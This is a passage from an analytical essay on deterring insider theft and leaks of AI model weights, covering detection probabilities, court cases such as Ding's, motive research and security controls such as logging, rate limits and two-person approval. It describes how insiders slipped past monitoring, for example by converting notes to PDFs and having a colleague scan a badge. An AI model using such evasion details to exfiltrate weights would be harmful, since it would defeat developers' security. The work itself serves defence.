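An insider who steals a model's weights goes to prison only if several people do their jobs. The company has to notice the theft and trace it to a person. Prosecutors have to charge that person and get them into a courtroom, a jury has to convict, and a judge has to order prison. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances at each step:

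P(prison) = P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(brought to court) × P(convicted) × P(prison sentence)

Each term is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did.

Nobody knows the real figures for AI developers, because unnoticed thefts aren't counted. The table uses invented figures for an engineer who quietly sells files to a competitor, a person who posts weights online anonymously, and an engineer who steals for a foreign sponsor and has somewhere to flee. The first number in each cell is the assumed chance that the step succeeds. The number in brackets is the overall chance of prison if that step's chance alone rose to 95%.

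| Step | Quiet sale | Anonymous posting | Foreign sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices the theft | 40% (33%) | 100% (no change) | 40% (18%) |
| Company or police trace it to the person | 80% (16%) | 30% (27%) | 80% (9%) |
| Prosecutors charge the person and get them to court | 60% (22%) | 50% (16%) | 30% (25%) |
| Jury convicts | 90% (15%) | 80% (10%) | 90% (8%) |
| Judge orders prison | 80% (16%) | 70% (11%) | 90% (8%) |
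| **Overall chance of prison** | **14%** | **8%** | **8%** |

Raising any one of these chances by a tenth raises the overall chance by a tenth. But a step that works 30% of the time could be made to work three times as often, while one that already works 90% of the time can hardly improve. So the most useful step to improve is the one that fails most often, and that differs between offenders. For the quiet sale, that step is noticing the leak, because the buyer has no reason to tell anyone. For the anonymous posting, it is finding out who did it, since everybody notices the leak within hours. For the foreign sponsor, it is arresting the engineer before they leave the country.

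A single security measure can make several steps toward punishment more likely to succeed. Good access logs help a company notice a theft and identify the account behind it, and they give prosecutors evidence for trial. If better logs raised the chance of noticing a quiet sale from 40% to 70%, and the chances of tracing it and of conviction to 95% each, the overall chance of prison would rise from 14% to 30% with no change in the law.

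Dismissal requires only the first two steps, so on the table's figures the engineer who sells quietly has a 32% chance of being fired, more than twice the chance of going to prison.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on software for its data centers. Ding took designs for the chips and software that Google uses to train its models, rather than model weights. According to trial evidence summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while negotiating a job with one Chinese technology company and then founding another.

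Most of the detail about how Google caught him comes from the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), which is the prosecution's account. The jury later convicted him of theft but did not have to rule on every part of that account.

Google logged employees' file transfers and monitored some of them. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided immediate detection by copying the material into a note-taking application on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDF files before uploading them. He uploaded more than 500 files this way over almost a year. Google noticed only when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023. Ding told a company investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

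On December 29, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and discovered the earlier uploads. It also reviewed camera footage and found that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Prosecutors said the employee was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The FBI made its first search on January 6, the day before the flight.

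If that account is right, Google's logs had held evidence against Ding for 19 months before anyone looked at it. He drew attention by coming back for more files and by pitching his company in public before he had left his job. If he had stopped in May 2023 and resigned quietly, Google might well never have looked at the evidence, even though it had a large security staff, data-loss prevention software and a system that compared badge scans with employees' login locations.

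Once Google investigated, the case moved fast for a federal prosecution. The uploads were easy to trace because they had gone to Ding's own accounts, and a grand jury indicted him less than ten weeks later. A trial jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Prosecutors had also offered no evidence that Ding passed the secrets to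 anybody, according to The Wire China. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Congress attached the longer maximum sentence, 15 years instead of 10, to the charge that requires more proof. This arrangement is common and reasonable, but it means that the longest maximum sentence in a statute is often the one least likely to apply.

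On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day. He also ordered two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The missing day could matter a good deal to Ding, a Chinese citizen, because US immigration law counts a theft conviction as an aggravated felony when the prison term is at least a year. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing.

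Ding's sentence was about a tenth of the maximum for a single count. In Becker's formula, S should be the loss an offender can actually expect, so an engineer who studies the case would enter about one year in prison, plus a felony record and the end of a career at Google. With a 14% chance of prison, a one-year term is an expected 1.7 months, compared with 17 months for the full ten years. Ding was also sentenced more than four years after the first upload. The engineer in the previous section, who expects AI to upend society soon, would discount a penalty that far away by more than two-thirds.

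Ding's prosecution is decent evidence about what happens after a company finds the files, but it is a poor basis for estimating the odds of being caught, because people only hear about thefts that somebody noticed. The most it suggests about detection is that even a well-equipped company can come close to missing a theft.

### A pardon, and a career that recovered

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left in 2016 with confidential files and soon went to work for Uber. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sued Uber in 2017, and the judge in that lawsuit, William Alsup, recommended that prosecutors investigate Levandowski (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). They charged him with 33 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

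A private company paid for much of the investigation because it had a rich competitor to sue. If an engineer posts a model's weights on an anonymous forum, the developer has no such defendant and less reason to spend years in court.

Levandowski never served the sentence. Alsup had let him postpone it because of the pandemic, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. An insider with influential friends may therefore think it quite likely that they would avoid punishment even after being sentenced. Most people can't expect a pardon, but a few pardons are enough to make the threat of punishment less believable to the well-connected.

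He also lost an arbitration in which Google took back a $120 million bonus and more, which drove him into bankruptcy. But he had already started another company by the time he was sentenced, and the law professor Eric Goldman told Rosenblatt that Silicon Valley "has a short memory of prior sins" when the person is valuable enough. This suggests that exposure doesn't always end a career in a small field. The most sought-after researchers may recover best, and they're also likely to have the widest access.

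### Leaks that nobody went to prison for

No one is publicly known to have gone to prison for leaking a large AI model's weights. The most famous leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask how the leak had happened. Meta never publicly identified the leaker.

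LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and Meta released its successor openly a few months later, so nobody had much reason to pursue a prosecution. A leak of a frontier model in 2026 would prompt a far larger investigation. But even an investigation of that size would have had trouble tracing the LLaMA leak, because many people had legitimate copies and nothing public suggests that Meta had marked them individually.

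In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar language model to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled the models of the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. He did not say whether Mistral had traced the leak through the watermark. Mistral apparently knew the source, whereas Meta may never have learned the source of its own leak. Mistral treated the incident as a joke, with Mensch commenting on the upload that the user might consider giving credit. No prosecution is known to have followed.

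An insider's chance of being punished depends heavily on whether the company wants to pursue the case. Prosecutors usually need the company to report the theft, hand over its logs and supply witnesses who can explain what the files were worth. A company that has lost its most valuable asset may prefer to hide the theft from customers and investors, and an insider who suspects this will think punishment less likely.

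*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization since Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The model was open only to selected companies. The group had access to it but not a copy of its weights. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information from an earlier breach at another company. The group still had access when Bloomberg wrote about it. Anthropic said it was investigating the report.

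About 40 companies had permission to use Mythos, and the security executive David Lindner estimated that this gave thousands of people access. If each of 3,000 people independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. With 50 people, it is about 0.5%. If the threat of prison cut each person's chance in half, the risk with 3,000 people would still be about 14%.

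Insiders can also change how a model behaves without copying anything. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorization and circumvented the company's review process, but it did not publicly name anyone. Three months earlier, Grok had been instructed to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI.

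These accounts come from the company, which has an interest in blaming an individual for an embarrassing product. If they're accurate, the episodes are small examples of unauthorized deployment by one person. The public noticed quickly both times because Grok posts its answers publicly. A change that affected only private conversations or a model used inside a company could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

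### Making theft easier to notice and trace

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The fifth is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged that reaching it would take years of work and government help.

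RAND's main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. It also recommends limiting the ways software can read the weights and setting up an insider-threat program. RAND was mainly concerned with preventing theft, but these measures also make a thief more likely to be caught.

Access logs are useful only if someone reads them. Suppose 2,000 employees each transfer 50 files a day, and monitoring software wrongly flags one transfer in a thousand. The security team gets 100 false alarms every day and will soon learn to skim them. If only 20 people can reach the systems that hold the weights, the same software produces one false alarm a day, which someone can properly investigate. Restricting access therefore makes a leak easier to detect as well as to trace, and it leaves fewer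 suspects.

Weights are also harder to disguise than Ding's documents because a frontier model's files can take up a terabyte or more. Developers can use this to their advantage by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that store the weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice and stop the transfer. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that a second person must approve access to weights. It also said that its new protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

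Requiring a second person's approval forces a thief to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague. If one employee in a thousand would help to steal weights, and approvers were assigned at random, only one pair in a million would consist of two willing thieves. In practice, people approve requests from colleagues they trust without checking carefully. While in China, Ding allegedly got a former intern to scan his badge for him, and whoever changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 got around an existing review process. The rule works better when the approver has to check something specific and software blocks the request until the check is done.

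Marked copies mostly help identify who leaked a model that was posted anonymously. The developer gives each customer or team a copy with very slightly different weights, in a pattern that doesn't affect the model's answers, and records who received which. If a copy turns up online, the pattern shows whose it was. But that may be a company with hundreds of employees, and heavy retraining may damage the mark. Marks also don't help if the leaker sells the files to a buyer who never publishes them. To make catching that seller more likely, a developer needs logs and limits on copying.

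To raise the perceived risk of being caught as well as the true one, a security team can tell staff that it records every access to the weights and investigates unusual transfers, without explaining exactly what triggers an alarm. Ding's employer had trained its staff and made them sign agreements, according to the indictment, but he could see that months of uploads had no consequences. Occasional questions about innocent transfers would probably have influenced him more than the code of conduct did.

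### A plane ticket and a copy abroad

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He is charged with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and is presumed innocent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

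The OpenAI case moved much faster than the Google case. According to the complaint described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone installed the device behind a television on about September 28 and OpenAI staff found it two days later. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates. The FBI arrested him on October 9. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12 (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

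Investigators can have very little time to act. The FBI searched for evidence against Ding one day before his flight and arrested Alfozan three days before his. A one-way ticket doesn't prove that someone is running away, and Alfozan was due to go on parental leave. If either company had acted a week later, though, its suspect might have been in China or Saudi Arabia, neither of which has an extradition treaty with the United States. In the table, the chance of getting the person to court would then fall close to zero, whatever sentence the statute provided.

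Court rulings have differed on the risk that Alfozan will leave the country. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that a judge held him without bail in October after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On November 24 the same judge agreed to release him with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that Alfozan was to pay half and that three longtime friends guaranteed the rest. His friends lose their money if he flees, so the court is relying on an informal sanction to keep him in the country.

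Prosecutors and the defense still disagree about what he did, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings from OpenAI on his computer, made throughout September, many of which included discussion of possible trade secrets. If that's true, someone had been recording for weeks before OpenAI found the device, so the discovery was slower than it seemed.

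A suspect who leaves the country may avoid trial, as an older case shows. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia (US Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*). They accused the employees of collecting private information about Twitter users for Saudi officials. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, was in Seattle, and a jury convicted him in 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia in 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and has never stood trial.

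A foreign sponsor can also offer a new job, a home and legal protection, which replace much of what the insider would lose if exposed. The United States can punish the sponsor's businesses instead. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). This might make other companies hesitate to hire a thief, but losing access to American banks is unlikely to deter a government that badly wants a frontier model.

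The speed of discovery also matters in a way that the chain of probabilities leaves out, because nobody can recall copied weights. If a company discovers a theft after a month, a prosecutor can still prosecute the suspect, provided the suspect is still in the country, but by then the copy may have reached a foreign laboratory or a file-sharing network. A developer that finds every theft within a week, but always after the copying has finished, could have an excellent record of convictions and still fail to keep its weights secret.

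## What insiders want, and how each motive responds to threats

For an engineer selling weights, the gain G in Becker's formula is mostly money, and a big enough threat can outweigh it. It is harder to say what would outweigh the pleasure of impressing friends or getting back at a manager, and people with those motives may never weigh that pleasure against the punishment. Nobody has collected data on people who leaked frontier models. The nearest evidence is about spies, employees who stole from their employers, and office workers who broke computer-security rules.

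### Why Americans have spied

The US Defense Department's personnel-security research center keeps a database of American citizens who committed espionage or closely related offenses. By 2015 it covered 209 people, most of them convicted, though a few defected or died before trial. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, divided them into three groups by when they began. Researchers gave each person one main motive and noted any others. The percentages below are calculated from Herbig's counts of people.

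| Motive | Main motive, 1947–1979 (68 people) | Main motive, 1980–1989 (74 people) | Main motive, 1990–2015 (67 people) | Played any part, 1947–1979 | Played any part, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 64% | 37% | 60% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 36% | 25% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 18% | 7% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please or help someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 33% |
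| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% | 15% | 7% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

Money was the main motive for almost two-thirds of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for little more than a third of those who began later. Herbig's summary gives 28% for the last group, but that is money's share of all the motives recorded, and most people had several. Two-thirds of the last group had mixed motives, compared with about a third of the first. Recognition was the main motive for only one of the 67 people who began after 1989, but it played some part for 18 of them.

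"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, so it covers both agents of foreign governments and committed communists. There is no equivalent category for people who leak because they think the public ought to know. Herbig attributes the growth in divided loyalties partly to easier travel and communication, which help people keep up ties abroad, and partly to the database now including more kinds of offense, such as breaking export controls.

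The database includes only people who were caught, and some motives probably make people easier to catch. It lists 25 people since 1990 who acted mainly for money and 24 who acted mainly from divided loyalties. Sellers may be easier to catch because they have to find a buyer and explain their sudden wealth. If investigators caught half of the sellers but only a quarter of those who acted from loyalty, the true totals would be 50 and 96, and money would be about half as common a motive as loyalty.

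The database also omits unpunished leaks. Between 2005 and 2009, government agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, and none led to an indictment. Only seven of the 209 people in the database are leakers. The database also excludes foreign nationals, so it could not include Ding or anyone else at an AI company who isn't an American citizen. Researchers judged the motives from published accounts, and caught spies tend to describe their own reasons favorably.

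Espionage has also paid badly. Of the 50 people in the last group whose payment is known, 34 received nothing, and none received as much as $1 million. Many were caught before they could hand anything over, and others never asked for money. A buyer might pay far more for a frontier model's weights, which would tempt people who would not risk prison for a few thousand dollars.

### Stealing from an employer

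*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), by Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, examines 48 such thefts. Many of the thieves took work they had helped to create, felt at least partly entitled to it, and wanted it for a new job or a business of their own. Others joined a leader who was recruiting colleagues for a bigger plan. The thieves commonly took files within about a month of leaving.

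People who feel entitled to the files may not think a law against theft applies to them. One of the employer's best threats, cancelling a thief's unvested shares, is also weaker against someone who is about to leave. Suppose an engineer has $6 million in unvested shares and a 30% chance of being caught. The risk of losing the shares adds $1.8 million to the expected cost of stealing. Once the engineer has accepted a job elsewhere, the threat no longer adds to that cost, because the shares will lapse on the last day anyway. The engineer could still lose their reputation, but a competitor who wants the files may not mind how they were obtained.

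Field studies of ordinary workplaces give the best evidence on how employees respond to the chance of being caught. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee followed 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by staff. Identifiable theft fell by roughly a fifth, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior and not because the restaurants replaced them.

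Nagin and three economists ran an earlier experiment at a telephone fundraising company, which they described in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could profit by inventing some. The company secretly varied how many of the bad pledges it reported back to its call centers. When it reported fewer, many callers cheated more, but a large share didn't change their behavior. Callers who thought the company treated its staff badly were the most likely to cheat more.

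Unfair treatment can also cause theft directly. Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. Monitoring and penalties did not change, but theft rose at both plants compared with a third where pay stayed the same. It rose much less at the plant where an executive had explained the cut in detail and expressed regret.

The amounts at stake in all these workplaces were tiny compared with the value of a frontier model, and a waiter who pockets cash may do it every week. But these studies recorded what employees did when the risk of detection or how they were treated changed, which surveys of AI staff could not do.

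### Showing off

Jack Teixeira was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a top-secret clearance. In 2022 he began sharing classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on Discord, a chat service. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he posted photographs of documents. Nobody paid him. Prosecutors said he was showing off, while his lawyers said he wanted to teach his friends about world events. On either account, he wanted the attention of a small group of people he had mostly met online.

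Superiors told Teixeira twice in autumn 2022 to stop looking into intelligence that his job didn't require. They caught him doing it again the following January, but he kept his access. Then a member of the chat group reposted some of the documents elsewhere, and they spread to bigger sites. The New York Times reported the leak on April 6, 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira, then 21, a week later. He pleaded guilty to six counts, each with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

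Teixeira faced decades in prison under the law, and he leaked anyway. We can't tell from one case how many other young technicians the same law deterred. But he had also learned from his own unit that being noticed led to a talking-to. If his superiors had suspended his access after the first warning, that might have scared him more than a maximum sentence he had probably never thought about, and it would have stopped him from leaking even if it hadn't scared him.

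A leaker who wants admiration has to tell someone. If 25 people see the material and each independently has a 5% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. This makes status-seekers easier to catch than quiet sellers, although Teixeira's secrets had spread worldwide before anyone caught him.

Older and more cautious people also leak for attention. Herbig describes Stephen Kim, a respected expert on North Korea's nuclear program who worked as a State Department contractor and had complained to colleagues about leaks to the press. In June 2009, the CIA released an analysis to Kim and 94 other analysts, and a Fox News reporter he had got to know published its contents the same day. Investigators traced the leak to Kim by matching badge records with phone calls and emails. When he tried to explain himself to the FBI, he mentioned that "someone values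 my views".

Many people would value an AI researcher's views, including journalists, investors and online followers. A researcher who wants to seem well informed is more likely to reveal what an unreleased model can do than to copy a terabyte of weights. Letting a friend try the model is also an easier way to show off than copying the weights, and it gives an outsider unapproved access.

### What employees say about sanctions

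The research closest to the case of AI staff is mostly surveys about misuse of company computers, such as copying software or reading files without permission. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Employees who expected harsher sanctions were less inclined to misuse the systems, but those who thought sanctions more certain were not clearly less inclined once severity was taken into account. The effects also varied with people's moral views. *Understanding the violation of IS security policy in organizations* (Cheng and colleagues, 2013), with 185 employees, and *Do it OR ELSE!*, a study of an organization with a strong security program, found the same result for severity and certainty.

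This is the reverse of what criminologists have found, but the contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, list the simple correlations from each study. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. In the survey by D'Arcy and colleagues, misuse had a correlation of −0.33 with perceived severity and −0.26 with perceived certainty, so certainty was hardly irrelevant. Its separate effect could disappear because employees who expect harsh punishment also tend to expect to be caught. If r is the correlation between those two beliefs, the effect of certainty with severity held constant is

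(−0.26 + 0.33 × r) / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, the effect of certainty is about −0.10 and the effect of severity is −0.27. A sample of 269 people is too small to distinguish −0.10 from zero.

The surveys also cover a different range of penalties: the sanctions an employer can impose, from an informal warning to dismissal. Nagin thinks crime falls steeply as punishment first rises from zero. An employee who expects to be fired will be more careful than one who expects a reminder email, but that is very weak evidence about whether 20 years in prison deters more than 10.

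Trang and Brendel combined 35 studies with more than 10,000 responses. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined 25 studies about following the rules and left out those about deliberate misuse. In the table, a higher number means that employees who expected more of the sanction reported better behavior.

| Studies | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trang and Brendel, formal sanctions, all studies | 0.29 | 0.33 |
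| Trang and Brendel, non-malicious conduct | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Trang and Brendel, at least partly malicious conduct | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cram and colleagues, following security rules | 0.11 | 0.41 for detection, 0.33 for punishment |

Overall, certainty is slightly more strongly correlated with behavior than severity is. Even a correlation of 0.33, when squared, accounts for only about 11% of the differences between employees. Severity is more strongly related to behavior when the conduct is malicious, which is the more relevant case for stealing weights, but the margins of error for severity and certainty still overlap. Trang and Brendel also classified only one study as fully malicious and had to pool it with surveys about conduct such as unauthorized access.

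The low figure for severity from Cram and colleagues should not carry much weight either, because the same group's later analysis of 95 papers put severity and detection in the same medium range. Their 2017 analysis is more useful for comparing sanctions with other influences. Employees' attitudes, their ethics and what they believed others expected of them all had correlations above 0.5, while rewards had almost no correlation. Managers also have the most trouble changing those attitudes, ethics and perceived expectations.

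Informal sanctions did about as well as formal ones in Trang and Brendel's analysis, with correlations of 0.23 for severity and 0.31 for certainty. But only four studies measured them, and those studies asked about losing a manager's respect or a promotion, not about losing several million dollars in shares.

All of these surveys rely on self-reports. Employees may hide their intention to break rules, even on an anonymous form. Respondents usually answer questions about punishment and about their future behavior in one sitting, and may try to make their answers consistent. Conscientious employees are also more likely to have read the policy, so knowing the penalty may be a sign of conscientiousness rather than a cause of good behavior.

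The wording of a question can even reverse a result. In the studies that Cram and colleagues combined, employees who expected rewards for following the rules were less likely to say they intended to follow them, but more likely to say they already did. Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between questions about imaginary scenarios and questions about people's own workplaces. That is only mildly reassuring, since both kinds of question can measure intentions without showing whether employees act on them, and few people planning to sell a company's most valuable files would admit it in a questionnaire.

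### Predictions for each motive

In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction directly supported by a field study of employees, and a dagger marks one supported only by surveys of employees. Both kinds of research covered misconduct far less serious than leaking a frontier model. The other predictions are inferred from individual cases, research on other offenders and the arithmetic of deterrence.

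| Motive | Longer prison sentence | Higher chance of capture | Informal sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Some effect, mostly on patient people | Strong effect* | Strong while shares and future jobs are at risk, weaker after resignation |
| Loyalty to another country | Little effect if escape looks possible | Strong if arrest comes before departure | Weak if a sponsor offers a new career |
| Grievance | Little effect | Moderate effect* | Weak if the person has given up on the job |
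| Status | Little effect | Strong if the company reacts quickly and visibly | Strong if the audience disapproves |
| Belief | Little effect, possibly backlash | Weak for those who plan to identify themselves | Depends on whose respect they want |
| Carelessness | Almost no effect† | Some effect, by encouraging care† | Some effect, but people may hide mistakes |

Unlike other leakers, sellers have to find a buyer they can trust. Herbig notes that at least ten people who began spying after 1989 handed over information in hotel rooms, where the FBI likes to set up stings and record the conversation. An engineer who knows this has to wonder whether an eager foreign buyer is an FBI agent. Stings therefore raise the perceived risk for people who want money, even at companies that monitor their systems poorly, but not for someone who plans to post the weights online.

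Some insiders help another government because they sincerely prefer it, and others because its officials have threatened their relatives abroad. Those who sincerely prefer it may accept the risk of prison, or at least expect the sponsor to protect them from it. Herbig found coercion in only two cases since 1990, but the database covers US citizens, and foreign employees with families in authoritarian countries may be easier to pressure. If a coerced employee has already done a small favor, the threat of a longer sentence makes them more afraid to tell the company. A credible promise of leniency for coming forward early would probably prevent more leaks than the extra years in prison.

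Monitoring can deter an aggrieved employee, as it did the fundraising callers, because many people with a grudge still want to keep their jobs. It can also become a grievance if managers introduce it clumsily. Monitoring is least likely to deter a person who has just been dismissed and wants to do as much damage as possible, so the company needs to remove that person's access before the dismissal meeting.

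Carelessness is rare among convicted spies but common in companies. In a 2022 survey of organizations, the Ponemon Institute attributed 56% of insider incidents to negligence and 26% to criminal or malicious insiders. A security vendor sponsored the survey, and companies differ in what they count as an incident. Careless employees gain only a little convenience and don't expect to cause a disaster, so they seldom think about the penalty for one. Cram and colleagues found that the severity of penalties had a correlation of just 0.04 with following specific rules, such as those about backups and antivirus software, compared with 0.29 for following security policies in general.

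Mixed motives make each threat less reliable. In the earlier example, the expected cost of selling a model's weights was $3.4 million, enough to deter an engineer from selling them for $3 million. If the engineer would also pay $1 million for the satisfaction of hurting a company that had passed them over for promotion, G would be $4 million and the same threat would fail. The company could raise the expected cost by monitoring its systems better, or try to settle the grievance.

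### What staff need to hear

A penalty can deter only people who have some idea that it exists. If a fraction k of staff know about a new law, and the law reduces the chance of leaking among them by a fraction d, it reduces leaks overall by k × d. This assumes that those who know and those who don't were equally likely to leak before. A law that would halve leaks if everybody knew about it would reduce them by only 5% if one employee in ten did. Raising the maximum sentence can increase d, but k stays at 10% until more staff learn of the law.

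Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that workplace security researchers have rarely examined the basic assumptions of deterrence theory. A company could easily check whether its staff know the penalties by asking what would happen to someone who copied a model's weights, and how likely the company would be to notice.

Telling employees about rules and monitoring seems to deter misuse. In the survey by D'Arcy and colleagues, employees who knew about their company's security policies, training or monitoring were less inclined to misuse computers. *Effectiveness of IS Security Countermeasures* (D'Arcy and Hovav, 2004) cites a 1990 study by Detmar Straub that found less misuse in organizations that distributed clear policies and used security software. It also notes that studies of individual employees had been inconclusive. The difference between organizations may arise because well-run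 companies have both better policies and better-behaved staff.

Accurate information can also reduce deterrence. An engineer who assumes that stealing AI secrets means ten years in prison would learn from Ding's case that it can mean less than one. A training course that quoted the maximum sentence would prompt staff to look up the sentences people actually received. The company would do better to talk about what it controls, such as how soon it suspends access and what happens to unvested shares. It shouldn't bluff about detection, because some of the engineers built the logging system and will tell the others what it misses.

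Timing probably matters as well, though the surveys didn't test it. A yearly course comes months before a future thief thinks of stealing anything. A better time for a warning is when someone opens the storage system for weights, and it can name the team that will review the session. Another good time is when an engineer resigns. A manager can tell them that the company checks the last few months of file transfers, including those made before they gave notice. That may matter more than any earlier warning, since the engineer no longer has unvested shares to lose. Contractors and outside testers need the same messages, even though they may never attend the company's training.

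Some messages should go to colleagues instead of potential leakers. Tips made up 22% of the known means of detection in Herbig's most recent group, second only to surveillance. People in Teixeira's unit had seen him looking at material he didn't need, and some failed to report all they knew. Employees may be more willing to report a colleague if they expect the first result to be a conversation and a temporary loss of access rather than a federal prosecution. A 20-year maximum sentence could therefore discourage reports and make detection harder.

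## People who leak on principle and accept punishment

Some insiders leak because they believe the public is entitled to know what they know, and a few of them expect to go to prison for it. Becker's condition for offending, G > p × S, can still describe such a person if G is the moral value of the act, M. But M can be so large that no sentence outweighs it, and punishment may add to the act's value by drawing attention to it. If A is what that attention is worth to the leaker, the person leaks when

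M > p × (S − A)

Suppose an engineer is sure of being caught. The public debate that a leak would start is worth $6 million to the engineer, who would pay $2 million to avoid two years in prison and $12 million to avoid 20. If punishment attracts no attention, only the 20-year sentence would deter the engineer. But if a 20-year sentence would make the case famous, and the engineer values that at $7 million, the net cost of the sentence falls to $5 million and the engineer would still leak.

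A harsher law backfires in this way only where A rises faster than S. That seems most likely at the low end of the penalty scale, where prosecution turns an unknown employee into a public figure. Raising a sentence from 10 years to 20 probably adds far fewer headlines than holding a trial in the first place.

Accepting punishment can also show that a leaker is sincere. A company can dismiss an anonymous leaker as bitter or bribed, but that is harder to believe of someone who stays to face a long sentence, because few people would do so for money. Martin Luther King Jr. made a related argument in his 1963 letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama. He wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept prison "to arouse the conscience of the community".

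### Five people who leaked US secrets

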